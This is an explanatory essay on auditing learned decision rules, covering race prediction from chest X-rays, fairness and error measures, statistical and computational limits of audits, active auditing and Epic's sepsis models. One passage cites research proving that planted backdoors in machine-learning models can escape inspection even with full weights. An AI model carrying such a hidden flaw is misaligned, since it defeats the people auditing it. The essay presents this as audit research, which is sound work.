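# Auditing algorithmic decisions that rest on patterns people cannot check

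## What it means for a learned pattern to be beyond human checking

Algorithms now inform many decisions about people's credit, health care and jobs, often using rules that nobody wrote. In machine learning, a training program uses a large set of past examples to fit a learned rule, which maps inputs to decisions. An audit is a structured check of a decision system against stated requirements, by someone who need not have built it. When a programmer or an official has written the rule, the auditor can start by reading it and asking an expert whether it makes sense. A learned rule may be unreadable, or contain nothing that an expert recognises, so the auditor has to look for other evidence.

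Medical imaging is a well-studied case. Radiologists have mostly assumed that an X-ray does not show the patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image-recognition networks to predict it, using patients' self-reported race as the correct answer. They had about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections in Boston, Stanford and at Emory University. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For X-rays from outside the training hospital, they report 0.91 to 0.99, and the individual results in their table range from 0.914 for Asian patients to 0.983 for Black patients. Results were 0.87 and 0.90 for chest CT scans from outside hospitals,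 and 0.81 for mammograms, which were tested only on images from the same source as the training data.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested people on the task in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years in chest imaging, looked at 480 chest X-rays balanced by race, sex and age, and did only marginally better than guessing on race. On the same images, a simple classifier on top of a diagnostic model's internal activity reached 0.78 for Black patients, though nobody had trained that model to recognise race. The panel was small and none of the radiologists had practised, so someone might still be able to learn the skill, but radiologists evidently do not pick it up through their work.

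Gichoya and colleagues then tested the explanations a doctor would think of. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, while the image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar index. Diagnostic labels alone gave at most 0.61, and the networks scored 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays with no finding. On the mammograms, breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 with age added. Because bone is on average denser in Black patients, the team clipped the brightest pixels, where bone shows, but the networks still reached 0.96 for Black patients on the Boston images and 0.945 on Stanford's. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65.

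The researchers also could not find where in the image the signal sits. They divided the X-rays into a three-by-three grid. Removing any one square reduced performance only a little, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole picture. They also applied a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and discards fine texture, and a high-pass filter, which does the reverse. The networks could still predict race after heavy filtering of either kind, even when the radiologists on the research team could no longer tell that a high-pass filtered picture was an X-ray. The networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site also still predicted race well.

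The signal was strong, but its carrier had not been identified. Gichoya and colleagues allow that some combination of features, including the ones they tested, could be partly responsible. Two of their tests are also weaker than the headline suggests. They concede that clipping bright pixels may leave some bone in the image. A network trained on data with equal disease distribution reached an AUROC of only 0.75, which could mean that disease carries part of the signal, or just that balancing left less to learn from. Later work puts more weight on how staff took the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) points to the camera view, and *RadDiff* (2026) points to non-biological confounders generally.

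### Too large to read, or readable and strange

People who call an algorithm a black box can mean different things. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish four complaints. A firm may keep its rule secret, or reading the rule may take training that most people lack. Both problems are older than machine learning. They think the other two, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness, set learned rules apart.

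A rule is inscrutable when its parts are so numerous and entangled that they "defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". The working test is simulation, meaning whether a person can take an input and work out in their head what the model will do with it. This is easier when the output changes at a steady rate as an input rises (linearity), keeps moving in one direction (monotonicity) and makes no sudden jumps (continuity), and when there are few variables. A credit score that adds five points for every year in the same job is easy to follow. A score that adds points until the fourth year, subtracts them until the seventh, jumps at the eighth, and does all of this differently depending on two hundred other variables is practically impossible to follow, even for someone who has the full formula.

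Learned patterns are even harder to check when the inputs are images, a problem that Selbst and Barocas mention but do not pursue. They focus mainly on lending and similar fields, where the inputs have names, such as length of employment. The inputs to an X-ray model are pixels, and the features that a network builds from them may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

A nonintuitive rule may be perfectly legible but lack a sensible explanation of why it should work. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which a marketer knows which shoes to advertise to you from the fruit you eat at breakfast. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because people had no expectations for the relationship to contradict. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help much, since the causes of human behaviour can be as strange and complex as any pattern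 in a data set.

People cannot read the rule a model uses to identify race from X-rays, and being able to read it would not be enough to explain or judge it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites a finding that an X-ray's histogram of grey values, which counts how many pixels have each brightness, is enough to identify race. A rule that uses this histogram could be short enough to print on a page, but a radiologist who read it would still be unable to say why it works or whether it should play any part in a diagnosis.

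This matters for auditors because most of the available remedies address only size. According to Selbst and Barocas, that is true of both the legal duties to explain credit decisions and the technical methods for simplifying models. People then judge the simplified rule by intuition, which catches obviously bad rules but helps little with strange ones. Some strange rules are worth having. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives the example of networks that predict blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina. An auditor who rejected every rule that no expert recognised would reject these too. Selbst and Barocas would have developers document how they built the model, including the options they considered and dropped, so that reviewers have more than intuition to rely on.

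### The basic measures

An auditor can count a rule's results instead of reading the rule. Suppose a model screens 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. It flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the model flags | 80 of 100, or 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the model leaves alone | 810 of 900, or 0.90 |
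| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 80 of 170, or 0.47 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | At 0.93, the X-ray with the collapsed lung scores higher in 93 of 100 random pairs |
| Group gap | Difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions | A bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women: 10 points |

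The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.10 here. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same model will flag 8 of them along with 99 others, so only 8 of its 107 flags will be right, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

In medicine, it is often unclear which decision is favourable, since a flag may lead to early treatment or a needless scan. Medical researchers usually compare error rates between groups instead, separately for sick and healthy people.

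Unlike the other measures in the table, AUROC involves no cut-off. A model gives each X-ray a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the X-ray counts as positive. If one group's scores are higher overall, the model may rank patients equally well within each group and still raise far more false alarms in that group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern among 117 chest X-ray models. No model showed a statistically significant race difference in AUROC within either of two hospitals. But at the Boston hospital, 107 models showed a significant race difference in false positive rate, and the typical gap between the highest and lowest race groups was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, 54 models showed a significant difference, and the typical gap was 6 false alarms. Smaller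 differences in AUROC could still be real, because in Boston a difference had to reach about 0.08 in the typical model to count as significant.

### Three questions for an audit

An auditor of a learned rule wants to know which pattern the model uses, whether that pattern holds beyond the data it came from, and whether relying on it wrongs some group. The X-ray studies show several reasons why a favorable answer to one of these questions should not be taken as a favorable answer to the others.

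The race predictions remained accurate at outside hospitals, which is about as much as one can ask of a learned pattern, but the researchers still could not identify the pattern behind them. Accuracy at other hospitals rules out some explanations, such as a quirk of one hospital's machines. It does not show which of the remaining explanations is correct, and predictions that relied on a practice shared by many hospitals would also remain accurate.

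Showing that a model can recognise race does not show that it harms anyone. Gichoya and colleagues say that they established no new disparities. They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, but their experiments don't support this, because they trained their networks to predict race and not to diagnose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied diagnostic models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained many versions of each model on the Boston X-rays, froze the internal features, and measured how well a new classifier could recover race, sex or age from them. Versions that encoded more of this information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs. This evidence is valuable, but it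 describes a trend across models, and Yang and colleagues note that a given model may encode race without using it for its prediction.

The same study then tested the models at other hospitals. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but fairness was less consistent. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative, meaning that models with smaller error differences in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In 3 more, the correlation was positive but weak. A hospital that buys a model based on another hospital's tests can therefore trust the accuracy figure more than the fairness figure.

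Finding a difference between groups reveals little about the pattern behind it. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their comparison with an image network whose weights were random, fitting only a simple classifier on top. The race difference in false positives was about 9 per 100, almost the same as with fully trained networks. The difference can therefore arise without anything the larger network learns in training.

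Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised 13 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients. But it caught the finding in only 50 of 100 Hispanic cases, compared with 70 of 100 White cases. Which group is worse off depends on whether false alarms or missed illness matters more. In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues consider missed illness the more serious error in screening. That seems right for most diseases, but it is a judgment about medicine and about what patients are owed, which further measurement of the model would not settle.

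### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out also depends on what the developer shares. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs of their choice and study the outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity and train it further. Some access falls between the two, for instance when auditors also get the probabilities behind each output. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

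An auditor can compute every measure in the table above using only queries, given cases with known answers and, for comparisons between groups, each person's group membership. Queries are a poor way to find failures that nobody thought to test for, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all and the auditor has to guess which ones to try. Recovering race from a diagnostic model's frozen features requires access to the model's internals. How far auditors need such access is in dispute.

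Casper and colleagues distinguish white-box access, which gives an auditor a full copy of the model's weights, from outside-the-box access, which the auditor needs to evaluate the training data. White-box access alone would have seriously limited the study of the race predictions. Gichoya and colleagues could test body mass index, diagnosis and scanner as explanations only because they had records of these for the patients and images in their collections.

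## What mathematics says an audit can establish

An auditor who can only query a model can measure how often it is wrong and calculate how far off that measurement is likely to be. Suppose the model detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. The auditor collects n new X-rays with known answers, runs the model on them and counts its errors. The true error rate is the model's error rate on the whole population that the X-rays came from. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 theorem about averages of independent measurements, the chance that the measured rate and the true rate differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

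Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)) at 95% confidence. With 10,000 X-rays, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model misreads 800 of them, the auditor can report a true error rate between 6.6% and 9.4%. The margin is wide because the inequality has to hold for every possible error rate. For a rate near 8%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of about 0.5 percentage points.

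The formula does not depend on how the model works. Once training is over, each new X-ray is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" at the model's true error rate. The same guarantee applies to a network with a billion parameters and a one-line rule that errs equally often, so it covers rules that nobody can read. Only the number of cases matters, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

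The guarantee holds only if the cases represent the population that the model will serve, which may change after the test. The cases must also be independent, and ten X-rays of one patient are not ten independent cases. In one comparison in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, the groups had 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients.

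The developer must not have used the test cases to choose the model either. If a developer tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 X-rays and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. A guarantee that covers all 1,000 models at once has a margin of 2.3 points instead of 1.4. If the developer searches an infinite family of models, complexity matters again, because the standard bounds grow with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family contains a model for every possible way of labelling them.

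A model can pass a test on new X-rays by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the data but has no stable link to the disease, as long as the new X-rays contain the shortcut too. Tests can also miss rare failures. If one X-ray in 10,000 is of a kind that the model always gets wrong, a random test of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. Reading the weights can miss flaws too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some planted flaws escape every efficient inspection, even by someone with the full weights.

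### The gap between two groups

The same reasoning applies to the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes the simplest method, which is to draw people at random from each group, query the model about them, and subtract one acceptance rate from the other. The number of queries grows with 1/ε², as it does for the error rate, but each group's rate has its own sampling error. This table shows the margin at 95% confidence when both acceptance rates are near 50%, where sampling error is largest.

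| People per group | Margin by the bell curve | Margin by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 19.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 19,200 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

If a bank approves 60% of 1,000 men and 50% of 1,000 women, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 14 points. That is enough to show that a gap exists, but not to decide whether the bank met a 10-point limit.

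Detecting gaps in error rates takes even more people, because a measure like sensitivity can only be calculated on patients who have the disease. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that reliably detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. That figure is uncertain, because an approximate formula in the same paper gives about 1,000. But most of the benchmark's 78 subgroups are too small by either estimate. Fifty-four have fewer than 500 patients, the median has 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30.

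If a group is small enough, a statistical test cannot detect bias against it even when every member is rejected. Suppose a model rejects half of all applicants and rejects all four members of some group. That would happen by chance one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An auditor using that threshold could never find this model biased against a group of four. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows how to calculate this limit on detection for a group of any size, so that an auditor can report which groups were too small to judge.

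### Searching every subgroup

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while treating some groups defined by both sex and race very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a model that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the model accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

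The number of combinations an auditor would have to check grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes/no attributes make 1,024 combinations, or 59,049 groups if the auditor may leave some attributes open, as in "women over 50" regardless of race. An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, using protected attributes such as race, sex or disability.

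An audit can score each subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the distance between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A group that makes up 20% of applicants and has a 70% acceptance rate, when the overall rate is 50%, scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This weighting lets each estimate use the whole sample, so the number of subgroups is not much of a statistical problem. Hoeffding's inequality can cover 1,024 estimates at once with less than three times the data that one estimate needs. However, the weighting can hide large disparities in small groups. At the same overall rate, a group that makes up 1% of applicants and is always rejected scores only 0.005, so an audit that tolerates scores up to 0.01 would pass the model.

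The harder problem is computation. Kearns and colleagues show that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to predicting the model's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. For example, if a model accepts 50 of 100 applicants, and a group of 20 contains 14 of those accepted, then 36 accepted and 44 rejected applicants are outside the group. A program that predicts "accept" for the group and "reject" for everyone else gets 14 + 44 = 58 decisions right, compared with 50 for guessing. Conversely, any rule of this kind that beats guessing picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate.

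Computer scientists call this prediction problem weak agnostic learning. If a family of rules contains one that beats guessing by some margin, the program must find a rule that also beats guessing, though perhaps by less. It must do so even if no rule in the family fits the data exactly. Under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, no program can do this quickly on every data set, even for simple families such as combinations of yes/no attributes or weighted scores with a cut-off. Auditing is at least as hard, because an auditing program could also be used to solve the prediction problem.

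This result concerns the worst case, and it matters most when there are many attributes. A laptop can check 59,049 groups, but 50 yes/no attributes make more than a quadrillion full combinations. Kearns and colleagues add that common learning methods, such as logistic regression, often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each data set separately, so a method that solves the prediction problem on the auditor's data also solves the auditing problem there. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression as the search method to train models on a data set about communities and crime. The models had roughly equal false positive rates across all the subgroups that a weighted score over 18 protected attributes could define.

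A heuristic search can miss a badly treated subgroup, however, so finding none does not show that none exists. If the search does find one, the auditor can confirm the gap on new cases with the arithmetic above.

Researchers have since studied whether auditing is easier when the data are well behaved. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that auditing can stay hard when the attributes follow a bell curve, even if the auditor only has to report whether a harmed subgroup exists, without identifying it. It also gives a workable approximate method for groups defined by a weighted score, provided the group's boundary passes through the centre of the data. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness results to these groups. The two findings are compatible because the running time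 of such a method can rise steeply as the auditor asks for more precision.

The choice of statistical test also affects what a search can find. *FairTree* (2026) compares two tests on simulated samples of 500 people in which the model made larger errors for a minority. One test reliably detected the difference even when the minority was 20% of the sample, while the other rarely detected it at any minority size. Many of the combinations that Kearns and colleagues worry about would be far smaller than 20%.

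### Choosing the queries

In active auditing, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose each new query, which random sampling does not do. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows which family the model belongs to, such as linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and apply a cut-off. Each answer rules out every model in the family that would have answered differently. Their algorithm computes the largest and smallest group gap among the remaining models, then picks the query that narrows this range most efficiently in the worst case. Once the range is no wider than 2ε, its midpoint is within ε of the true gap.

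Under favourable conditions, an auditor can learn an entire linear classifier with d inputs to precision ε in roughly d·log(1/ε) queries. For ten inputs and a precision of one percentage point, that is about 46 queries, compared with 10,000 for random sampling, ignoring constant factors in both figures. The best possible algorithm would take too long to run, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical version that needs somewhat more queries.

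Yan and Zhang also want the result to survive a change of model. A company could pass the audit and then switch to a different model in the same family that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Suppose the auditor has queried a random 10,000 of a group's 20,000 members, and the family is flexible enough to contain every possible set of decisions. The company could then reverse its decisions on the other 10,000 and shift the group gap by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang therefore choose queries so that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same gap. Even so, any certificate based on queries is weaker if the company can change the model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that no choice of queries does better than random sampling when the company's models can fit any data.

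Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that Yan and Zhang's scheme leaves honest companies almost no room to update their models, because a model that must keep all its answers to the auditor's queries can hardly change. In their own scheme, the company tells the auditor which models it might move to, and the auditor works out which of them would keep the group gap the same. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding one such model and finding all of them are both possible for any finite set of models, while for infinite sets, whether each is possible depends on how complex the set is. Keeping the gap the same does not protect individuals, since two models can have identical gaps and accept entirely different people.

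*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) covers audits of several groups at once and defines the gap as the largest difference between any two groups. Its method learns only how the model's decisions compare across groups and does not try to reconstruct the model. Companies may find this attractive, since an auditor who reconstructs a model has in effect copied it. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to 1/ε multiplied by a measure of how complex those comparisons can be. At a precision of one percentage point, 1/ε is 100, whereas the 1/ε² of random sampling is 10,000. The query counts are not directly comparable, because each query in this method covers people from several groups.

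An auditor of a large language model has no manageable list of possible models to work through, so Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use small language models as stand-ins. They train two of these to match the answers collected so far, one with the largest possible difference in AUROC between groups and one with the smallest, then query the audited model on the texts where the two disagree most. They first tested this on a hate-speech detector into which they had built a gap of about 0.14. The average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling with a fixed share from each group.

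Hartmann and colleagues then audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, on guessing people's occupations from short biographies. Their method needed 340 queries to reach the same precision, against 1,748 for random sampling, though it did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The real gaps between men and women were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. They also warn that their intervals carry no guarantee when the stand-ins are built differently from the audited model. An auditor who uses this method saves queries but gives up the assurance that makes random sampling attractive, which seems unwise if the auditor has to defend the result in court.

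### Who has to prove what

Someone has to decide how to treat a measured gap whose margin of error includes the legal limit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats this as a choice between two hypothesis tests. In a hypothesis test, the auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor can presume that the model complies with the rule and then has to prove a violation, or can presume that it doesn't, which leaves the company to prove compliance.

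The choice of presumption affects how much data the company will share. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's Local Law 144, which has required yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify whether the auditor should presume compliance or a violation. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely proves a violation. If the auditor presumes a violation, the employer has a reason to hand over more.

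Another problem with the wording of the rules is that statistical significance can only count against a presumption, so an auditor who presumes that there is no gap can never obtain a statistically significant finding that there is none. If the true gap is 8 points and the auditor has 200 people in each group, the margin of error is almost 10 points, and the audit will miss the gap nearly two times in three. With a sample this small, a report of "no significant gap" is weak evidence that the model has no gap.

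An auditor can instead use an equivalence test to show that a gap is small. The auditor sets a limit in advance, assumes the gap exceeds it, and passes the model only if the data rule that out. *Same Model, Different People* reports such a test on a small neural network that predicts whether people are employed. The gap between the sexes was 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 4.6, so the network had a clear gap but still met a 5-point limit. Whether 5 points is acceptable is a legal question, and so is which gap to measure, since fairness measures can conflict.

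Shifting the burden of proof can cause fair models to fail an audit. Suppose a model has no gap, and the auditor passes it only if the whole 95% interval lies within 5 points of zero. With 1,000 people per group, the model would pass only about one time in five. With 5,000 per group, it would almost always pass. A small employer may never have that many applicants, so a strict presumption of non-compliance could rule out tools that treat everyone alike. This seems a reason to set the burden according to how much data a company could realistically provide.

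Hartmann and colleagues prefer that auditors report the interval first and reach a verdict later. They suggest declaring a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit. An interval is more informative than a pass or fail, but that rule makes compliance the default, which again gives the employer a reason to share little data.

A verdict near the limit can also depend on how the computer runs the model. Companies often store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. *Same Model, Different People* reports that the employment network no longer passed the equivalence test after this change. The paper also examined 60 simple verdicts on whether a measured gap was above or below 5 points. Changes in the arithmetic reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit, and none of the other 43.

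Cen and Alur add that the usual guarantees apply to one test on one sample. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model with no gaps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each test, but has to know how many tests there will be. That is difficult when regulators audit the same model year after year and choose new tests based on earlier results.

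## Tests on new data and in new places

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Such a test supports statistical conclusions only about the population the cases came from. External validation uses cases from another place, time or population. Neither test requires anyone to know which pattern the model uses, and some philosophers and doctors conclude that people may rely on a rule they cannot read if it has passed enough of these tests. A model that predicts sepsis in American hospitals is a good case for examining this view, because researchers outside the company that sells it have tested it at many sites.

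### The case for relying on validation

Defenders of this view often start with the example of drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few medical theories are as complete as the physics that lets an engineer explain why a bridge will hold. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a biological reason to expect them to work.

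Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying. On this view, a hospital that chooses an explainable model over a more accurate one again puts theory ahead of results, and some patients will go undiagnosed. Doctors' judgment can be opaque too. Experienced clinicians often cannot say exactly how they adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses.

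Under this argument, a model would need much more than a good score on held-out data. Regulators would approve it for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would test it in varied settings to find where its accuracy falls. Hospitals would then compare it with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a more general version, developed for computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, so if justification required this, scientists would be justified in believing hardly any of their simulations. Durán and Formanek rely on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process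 that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and in it the reliable process is the simulation.

Standard reliabilism does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do. They list four sources of evidence:

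- **Verification and validation:** programmers check that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists compare the results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers build the model in substantially different ways and see whether the versions agree.
- **Track record:** earlier simulations of the same kind have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert judgment:** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic.

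Each source has to be reliable too. For example, a simulation that starts from a random arrangement of people is worthless if its random number generator does not produce random numbers. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that staff are justified in trusting its doses if it has been reliable. They add that explanations do not remove the problem, because a program that produces a simplified account of a black box is itself opaque, so people need a reason to trust it too. But they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency.

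The theory fits learned rules less well than simulations. A climate simulation starts from equations that people wrote down, so a programmer can check the software against them. There are no such equations for what pneumonia looks like in an X-ray. Checking the code can show that training ran as intended, but not that it produced a good rule. Durán and Jongsma accept that some of the evidence would have to change for AI, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning with a longer list of evidence, including performance metrics and the research culture behind an algorithm. For most learned rules, though, most of the evidence has to come from validation and track record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the result as "defeasible reasons" to use a system's outputs, meaning reasons that later evidence can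 overturn.

According to Durán and Formanek's account of reliabilism, a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. People know roughly what an espresso machine needs to work as well tomorrow as it did today. If nobody knows what a rule depends on, it is much harder to tell whether two hospitals are similar in the ways that affect its reliability.

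### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. A person could in principle read such a rule, but this one was proprietary.

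Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of the model, covering 11 sites, and found an average of 0.65. The sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, so none reached the bottom of Epic's range. In a 2021 University of Michigan study included in the review, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the chosen cut-off, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

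*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits in Houston. Only 7.6% of alerts came within the six hours before sepsis began. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for this window, but that figure leaves out 1,703 sepsis cases in which an alert came at another time. If these count as misses, the sensitivity is about 10%. Over the whole hospital stay, 41.5% of sepsis cases had an alert, but half of those alerts came after sepsis began.

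The model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises in response partly reflects that suspicion. Such a model can look accurate on old records and still give the doctor no new information. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that this contributed to the gap between Epic's results and those of outside researchers. They also mention the model's limited ability to generalise and outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. None of the studies here measures how much each factor contributed.

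Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The tools with at least two studies compare as follows.

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside studies | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
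| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Outside results for the deterioration tool almost exactly matched Epic's figure. The gap for the end-of-life tool is harder to interpret, because two of the three outside studies included only cancer patients. The third covered more than 215,000 people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82, so the choice of patients probably explains part of the difference. Patel and colleagues also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, so the true averages could be lower.

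### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the first version. According to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, using live scores from just after each system introduced it. All four had retrained it on local records. The new version did better than the first at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, which was about right this time. The result supports those who put accuracy before readability, although local retraining may explain some of the improvement.

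The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Sepsis among included encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

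In 10,000 encounters at Michigan, 410 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag 246 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. Of the 1,876 flags, 246 would be right, or 13%. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, has the highest AUROC and the lowest rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis, but its flags are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

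A hospital cannot simply copy another's cut-off. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would raise more false alarms if it used Michigan's cut-off of 14. AUROC cannot reveal this problem because it does not depend on a chosen cut-off.

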